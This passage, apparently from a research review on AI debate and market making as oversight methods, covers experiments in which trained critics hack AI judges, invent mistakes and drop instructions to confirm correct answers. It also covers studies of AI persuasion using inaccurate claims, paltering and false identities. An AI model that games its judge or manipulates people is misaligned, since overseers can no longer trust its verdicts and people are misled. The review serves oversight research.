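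The team considered lasting accuracy more important than a higher peak. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when a model has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse with further training. The comparison may slightly favor debate. To keep training stable with two roles, the researchers used a learning rate four times lower and trained the generator on only half of each batch. A generator that learns more slowly might take longer to discover how to fool the judge.

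### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms, won almost every debate and caused answer accuracy to collapse. The researchers restored the balance by limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words. They think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

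Even with the limit, the critic used emphatic formatting and exaggerated small ambiguities. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded for defeating them. In the post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. On this view, a dishonest critic is acceptable as long as the generator's answers are good, since users will see only those answers. But the team also says the critic's behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence".

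The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Judge hacking began sooner, and the critic started to invent mistakes. Letting the generator reply raised answer accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. Kenton et al. (2024) and Elasky et al. (2026) found no benefit from extra rounds, but neither group trained its debaters to win.

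Another test showed that a debater can know the right answer and still struggle to convince a judge. The researchers trained the critic with the answer key, rewarding it whenever the judge reached the right verdict. The critic could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The researchers suspected that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was reluctant to change its mind.

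### Better answers from a worse judge

Answers can improve even when a debater learns to hack the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way on easier mathematics problems, also with a weaker AI judge. Answers became more accurate even though the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose the critic learns to make almost any solution look bad:

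| Stage of training | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy if half the solutions are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| Late | 15% | 5% | 55% |

The judge now rejects most correct solutions but is still three times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, so training methods that compare several attempts at the same problem can keep pushing the generator towards correct answers. For an observer, a "yes" still triples the odds that a solution is correct, but a "no" now lowers those odds by only about a tenth, when it used to halve them. Rising answer accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the judge's verdicts still track truth.

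In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, studied such effects without training a model. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. This let them calculate what would happen if each side picked the option that did best with the judge. Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge liked most raised the win rate on programming problems but lowered answer accuracy. On a set of visual puzzles, the same selection raised answer accuracy by about 20 points.

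Adding a critic reduced judge hacking, but choosing the most effective criticisms brought no clear further benefit. This casts some doubt on the idea that both debaters need to improve together. The DeepMind team reached a different conclusion because its preliminary runs with an untrained critic did no better than runs with no critic.

The difference may come from how much each method lets the generator learn. Arcadia's method chooses the best option for each problem separately, so the generator can't carry a trick from one problem to the next. In the DeepMind experiments, ways of persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. An untrained critic might be good enough against a generator that only selects from its usual solutions, but not against one trained over thousands of attempts. Arcadia's main experiments also used only 28 problems, too few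 to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

### Three possible curves

Suppose researchers plotted judge accuracy against debater skill, with the judge and the questions held fixed. Accuracy could keep rising if each improvement helps honest debaters more than dishonest ones. It could level off if both sides start to gain equally, or if the judge can't follow better arguments. It could also rise and then fall if debaters first learn to find real mistakes and later learn to exploit the judge. The numbers below are invented.

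| Debater skill | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy levels off | Accuracy rises, then falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 80% | 74% | 70% |
| 5 | 85% | 74% | 58% |

An experiment that stopped at level 3 would find almost the same results in all three cases.

The evidence that judges' accuracy keeps rising as debaters improve comes from experiments with an information gap, where debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. It includes Khan and colleagues' original result, the four-point gain from self-play training, and a small increase in Kenton and colleagues' comparison. In each case, better debaters could help simply by choosing more relevant passages from the text.

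Engels and colleagues' results fit a flat curve, as do the comparisons without an information gap. The main DeepMind debate runs look similar, since answer accuracy rose and then stayed roughly constant. But the horizontal axis there is training time, not debater skill. When the researchers matched debaters from different stages of training against each other, both roles seemed to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through, which may be why accuracy levelled off.

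Accuracy rose and then fell most clearly when the generator had no opponent. This shows what strong training can do to a fixed judge, but the claim about debate concerns two debaters that improve together. The collapse with an unrestricted critic and the decline with the weakened judge are more relevant to that claim. Arcadia also noticed that answer accuracy was starting to fall on some problems even with a critic, although the sample was too small to be sure.

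To tell the curves apart, researchers would need to keep testing stronger debaters until they were well beyond the judge's ability, and confirm at each stage that the latest version still beat earlier ones. They would also need separate skill ratings for debaters defending correct and wrong answers. If accuracy fell because the wrong side's rating was catching up, the advantage of defending the correct answer would be shrinking. If both ratings had stopped rising, the experiment could no longer show how greater skill affects accuracy.

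Testing several judges of different ability would also help. If accuracy starts to fall sooner with weak judges than with strong ones, researchers could estimate how far ahead of a given judge the debaters can safely get. The results with DeepMind's weakened judge suggest such a pattern, but two levels of judge are too few to establish a trend.

None of these training studies had people judge the debates as training went on. Researchers could save the debaters at several stages and have people judge debates from each one, using questions with an answer key. If human accuracy fell while the AI judge's held steady, researchers relying on the AI judge would miss the problem. If only the AI judge's accuracy fell, the debaters would probably have found tricks that don't work on people. Such a test would be expensive because an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 74% to 70% would require about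 2,000 independent verdicts at each of the two stages. That total of about 4,000 is more than four times the 953 verdicts that Khan and colleagues collected in their final test with people.

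## Persuasion without an opponent, and manipulation

Several large experiments have measured how much AI systems can change people's minds when nobody argues back. They are relevant to debate and market making because every exchange starts with a one-sided argument. A reply, or the adversary's next argument, then has to undo any unwarranted effect of the first argument.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

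*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making.

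Other writers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes it as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses the word more broadly, because people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion usually mix rational and non-rational methods. It also suggests that one sign of manipulation is that, on reflection, people feel "played" and can't understand their own motives.

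El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between the two is "hard to sustain in practice". The bridge example shows why. Suppose a debater writes that an engineer as careful as the judge will have noticed the wrong grade of steel in the load test. The point about the steel is true, but the compliment is flattery. If the judge would have accepted the point without the flattery, it made no difference. Otherwise, the judge reached a true belief because of the flattery.

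A debater could list 60 accurate facts in the bridge's favour and leave out the faulty soil survey. The judge could inspect any one of these facts, so each looks like rational persuasion. But a judge with ten minutes has only ten seconds per fact, and checking all 60 would not reveal the omission. El-Sayed and colleagues count such cherry-picking as a technique that can manipulate people.

A judge can also accept a sound argument for a bad reason. Suppose a debater presents a correct stress calculation and the judge accepts it because it looks professional. If the debater chose language the judge couldn't understand, El-Sayed and colleagues would call this manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. If the calculation was clear and the judge didn't read it, the debater did nothing wrong. Either way, the judge would have accepted a faulty calculation that looked the same, so the verdict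 doesn't track the truth.

Preventing manipulation is therefore not enough to make verdicts track truth, because good reasons can also lead to a false conclusion when an important fact is missing. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who is rationally persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal without being told that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

### What the rewards leave out

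The rewards in debate and market making don't depend on how an argument changes the judge's mind.

*AI safety via market making* even calls the trader's actions "manipulations" when it introduces the market analogy. If the price of a "yes" share is p and the trader's action changes the event's probability to p′, the expected profit on each dollar is

p′/p − 1, for "yes" shares

(1 − p′)/(1 − p) − 1, for "no" shares

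The trader can therefore profit from a change in either direction. In the training scheme, the manipulations are arguments. Hubinger's term covers honest arguments as well as deceitful ones, and the formulas treat both alike. If "yes, the bridge is safe" trades at 0.80 and the trader can lower the probability to 0.60, "no" shares bought at 0.20 become worth 0.40. The trader's money doubles whether the judge learned about the steel or read an invented story about a collapse.

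Developers could penalise manipulation, but they would need a way to detect it. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that human raters may not notice manipulation, and may even rate it highly when it takes the form of agreeing with them. They also describe classifiers that Jigsaw, a Google unit, trained to recognise fearmongering, scapegoating and similar techniques. Such techniques often have recognisable wording, but manipulation through a selection of accurate facts may not, so classifiers might miss it.

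### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with some of the most skilled human persuaders the researchers could recruit. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

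The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The table gives each group's effect compared with a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
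| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. Their deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the improvement in their own persuasiveness could have been due to chance.

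The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When it had to match their length and speed, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters, to within about 1.7 points. Because the experiment changed both at once, we can't tell which mattered more.

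Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across the groups of people and AI systems, those that made more claims were generally more persuasive. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims independently, so this is a correlation, but it fits the example of the 60 facts. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a listener has about 23 seconds per claim, including the time to write replies.

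Listeners were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A judge's impression of a debater's honesty would then be a poor guide to the accuracy of the debater's claims.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI could therefore change what people did as well as what they said, although the stakes were very small.

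These experiments show how strongly an unopposed AI can persuade people, but they don't measure judge accuracy, because the policy questions had no answer key and the charity appeal had no right or wrong answer.

### More information, less accuracy

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), checked whether the information was correct. It had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values changed opinions less than the instruction to be persuasive, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

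The most effective method therefore looked like rational persuasion. But when the newer of two versions of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten. Using 25 and ten as round figures, listeners heard about 15 accurate claims and ten inaccurate ones, instead of about eight and two.

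The researchers also tested a mild form of optimising for persuasion. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With openly available Llama models, choosing replies this way made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Khan and colleagues selected debaters' arguments in a similar way, but in this study the model predicted human reactions and the speaker had no opponent.

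Falsehoods may be a by-product of trying to make more claims rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it didn't become more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, inaccurate claims had no clear extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. This is only partly reassuring for a judge, because inaccurate claims didn't make the persuader less convincing either.

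### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Testing whether truth helps a persuader requires questions with known answers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued either for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the model arguing against the theory was nearly always on the right side. The instructions allowed the model to lie in all but one experiment.

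The table shows how far belief moved, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the direction the model argued for.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, neither side had a consistent advantage. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than those against them. But the true side produced very large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

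These results are evidence against any simple claim that false positions are harder to argue for. But Irving and colleagues had claimed that lying is harder than *refuting* a lie, and the experiments didn't test this because they included no opponent. They do show the size of the effect an honest opponent would have to overcome.

The instruction to be accurate cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds compared with standard GPT-4o, and had little effect on the honest side. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory, and sometimes argued against it after starting to present accurate facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as before. Even without the accuracy instruction, GPT-5.2 usually ignored instructions to promote a theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

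Accurate statements could still mislead. In the first three experiments, arguments for the theories still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means creating a false impression with true statements. Checking claims one at a time, as the quotation checks in the story debates do, would not catch it.

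People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by at most nine points. A judge who had to defend the verdict publicly might be similarly cautious, but the experiment didn't test judging.

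### What the corrections suggest about an endpoint

After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them. A second AI then rebutted the first model's false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below where it had started.

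This supports one of the hopes behind debate and market making. What people believe after hearing one side can be very different from what they would believe after hearing the reply, and a false belief doesn't necessarily become fixed.

The final belief in these experiments still isn't an endpoint, because the first AI had no chance to answer the correction and might have won people back. The correction also came with the researchers' own statement that the first AI had misled people. In a real debate, honest and dishonest debaters can both make that accusation, and the judge has no trusted referee to settle it.

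Some evidence suggests the result wasn't just due to who spoke last. In the fourth experiment, participants who had heard arguments against a theory also received corrections of any false claims in those arguments, and their belief in the theory stayed low. Correcting errors on either side therefore left people closer to the truth. But the correcting AI was always honest, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if both sides kept arguing.

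Over the longer term, persuasion could also make people worse at reasoning about later arguments. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the greater danger may come after developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, if people still lack the philosophical competence to handle persuasive systems. A reply that would correct a careful judge might not correct one who had learned to dismiss that kind of reply. The corrections came right after a short conversation, so they provide little evidence about this longer-term effect.

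### The laboratory and the world

Several writers argued in 2026 that such experiments exaggerate AI's influence on society. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) accepted that AI beats professionals at narrow experimental tasks, but estimated that its overall persuasive ability is between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. The estimate covers much more than argument, including building relationships and influencing large groups. It is based mainly on how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had in the world so far.

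Simon thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. The experiments avoid this problem by paying people to take part. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigns. This is a saving, but not a dramatic one. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also doubted that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI.

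The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. They also found no lasting effect on donations.

Linch suggests that experiments might instead understate what AI can do, because researchers usually forbid the more dishonest methods. In OpenAI's tests, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted the model's arguments on the forum, the accounts they used reached about the 98th percentile. Some of those accounts claimed false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor.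 The two figures come from different measures, so false identities may not explain the whole difference.

Most of the reasons for doubting AI's influence on society don't apply to a judge. Developers choose the judges and can pay them to read every word, so the debater already has their attention. The judge also gives the verdict immediately, and training uses it before the effect of the persuasion fades. In these respects, judging a debate is more like a laboratory persuasion experiment than an election campaign. The main difference in the judge's favour is that an opponent answers the debater's arguments.

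### A judge who votes on something else

Even a judge who hears both sides, believes only true statements and isn't manipulated might give a verdict that doesn't answer the question. Joe Collman argued this in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, which gave the earlier example of a debater who responds to 2 + 2 with a plan to prevent human extinction. Collman thought judges would usually be tempted to reward such a plan when debaters are extremely capable, because those debaters would nearly always know something far more valuable than the answer. They would then do best by using their limited space for that information and persuading the judge to reward it.

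Collman expected the change to be gradual. Debaters might start by clarifying or extending the question, then add useful information to their answers, and eventually leave the answers out. He thought this could begin soon after a system became better than its users at choosing what to ask next.

Collman compared the judge to someone in a burning building who has asked when to have lunch. One debater suggests one o'clock, and the other says the building is on fire. Almost anyone would want to reward the warning, and he didn't think people who would reward the lunchtime answer should have much influence over an AI system's values.

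One objection is that the judge could reward the direct answer and ask about the more valuable information later. Collman replied that delay is harmful if the information would reduce the risk of extinction, and that a capable debater could point this out. A commenter also objected that if ignoring questions is bad for the system, a rational judge would know this and refuse to reward it, so only an irrational or manipulated judge would vote for the wrong answer.

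Collman answered that a judge can accept the general rule and still think a particular case deserves an exception. Sometimes the judge will be right, which makes unjustified exceptions harder to detect. If developers see a debater win without answering the question, they can't easily tell whether the judge had a good reason or fell for a trick.

Another commenter doubted that perfect debaters would offer anything useful. The commenter compared the human mind to a program with bugs, and argued that a debater searching hard enough for winning text would find something that exploits them. For example, it might offer a plan for a perpetual motion machine with a tiny mistake hidden in the proof. Collman accepted that debate could fail in such ways, but stressed that his own argument applied even if everything else worked.

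The discussion also covered what would happen after training, when verdicts no longer change the debaters. Collman thought that debaters who knew training had ended would probably go back to answering questions if their only argument for ignoring the questions concerned the training signal. But developers would have had little control over what the system learned during training.

Collman was more than 99% confident that perfect debaters would cause this problem for human judges who care about consequences, but less sure about its practical importance. The argument is weakest in its step from perfect debaters to real ones. No debater in the experiments described so far had information valuable enough to tempt a judge away from answering the question. If the problem is real, it probably also affects market making. An adversary could argue that the judge should report a particular probability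 because reporting it would affect future training, and an accurate predictor would learn to forecast that report.

### Defences

El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that AI debaters could be trained to point out manipulation. This might work well against selective use of facts if the opponent knows what was left out. An opponent who gains by mentioning the soil survey can outweigh 60 facts about steel with one sentence. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments are also encouraging. Judges may need help spotting manipulation, since most participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell which side had used rhetoric.

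An opponent can also make false accusations of manipulation, so a judge should give an accusation little weight unless the opponent points to something the judge can check, such as a misquoted sentence or an omitted fact. Exposing manipulation does not help with Collman's problem, because the debater in that case may have been completely open about what it was doing.

Cross-examination could make omissions easier to find. The opponent could ask a saved copy of the debater to list the facts it knew that weakened its case, then compare the list with the argument. However, the copy may have been trained to protect its case, so this list might be selective too. El-Sayed and colleagues see a special advantage in inspecting a model's internal workings, because this doesn't depend on people judging text that may be manipulative. But they also say large models are too complex for current methods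 to do more than isolate particular behaviours.

Keeping messages short has better experimental support as a protection. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages removed its advantage over expert humans, but the limited AI still changed opinions about as much as the coached debaters, whose effect was 9.7 points. Restricting debates to text removes faces and voices, but it offers little protection by itself because AI out-persuaded people in text alone.

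Collman thought short exchanges might also help keep judges answering the question, if each judge saw only one small step of the debate. A judge might then see the conclusion "ignore the instructions" without the argument for it, and would probably keep following the instructions. A commenter added that a very tight limit might leave room only for a hint the judge could check. Collman was still reluctant to say that a superintelligent debater couldn't persuade a well-trained judge in 1,000 characters. A tight limit would also exclude some honest explanations.

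A fixed set of answers mostly solves Collman's problem but does not prevent ordinary manipulation, since flattery can sway a judge towards answer B as easily as towards a plan to save the world. It can also be slow, because finding one answer among a million takes about 20 yes-or-no questions even if each question halves the possibilities. Developers could add "none of these" to every list for questions that rest on a misunderstanding, although the judge would then learn that something was wrong without learning what.

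Developers could also try to make the debaters more honest by instructing them to be accurate, which worked well in the conspiracy experiments. But those experiments didn't reward the model for persuading people. In debate training, the reward would work against the instruction whenever a misleading argument was more likely to win. DeepMind's critic, for example, largely stopped following its instruction to confirm correct solutions.

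Collman considered choosing a judge firmly committed to following rules, whatever the consequences. He doubted that anyone would always keep to the rules, and didn't think developers should want a system built on such a person's values. Training might still help with less extreme cases, and he expected the choice of judge to affect how capable debaters would have to be before the problem appeared.

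Collman also considered adding an AI advocate whose only job is to remind the judge of the rules. A debater that expects the advocate to succeed will answer the question from the start. The advocate therefore mostly matters when the debater expects it to fail, and its chance of success is then perhaps 30%. Collman called this a "saving throw" and concluded that getting reliable answers from highly capable debaters would probably require a non-human judge.
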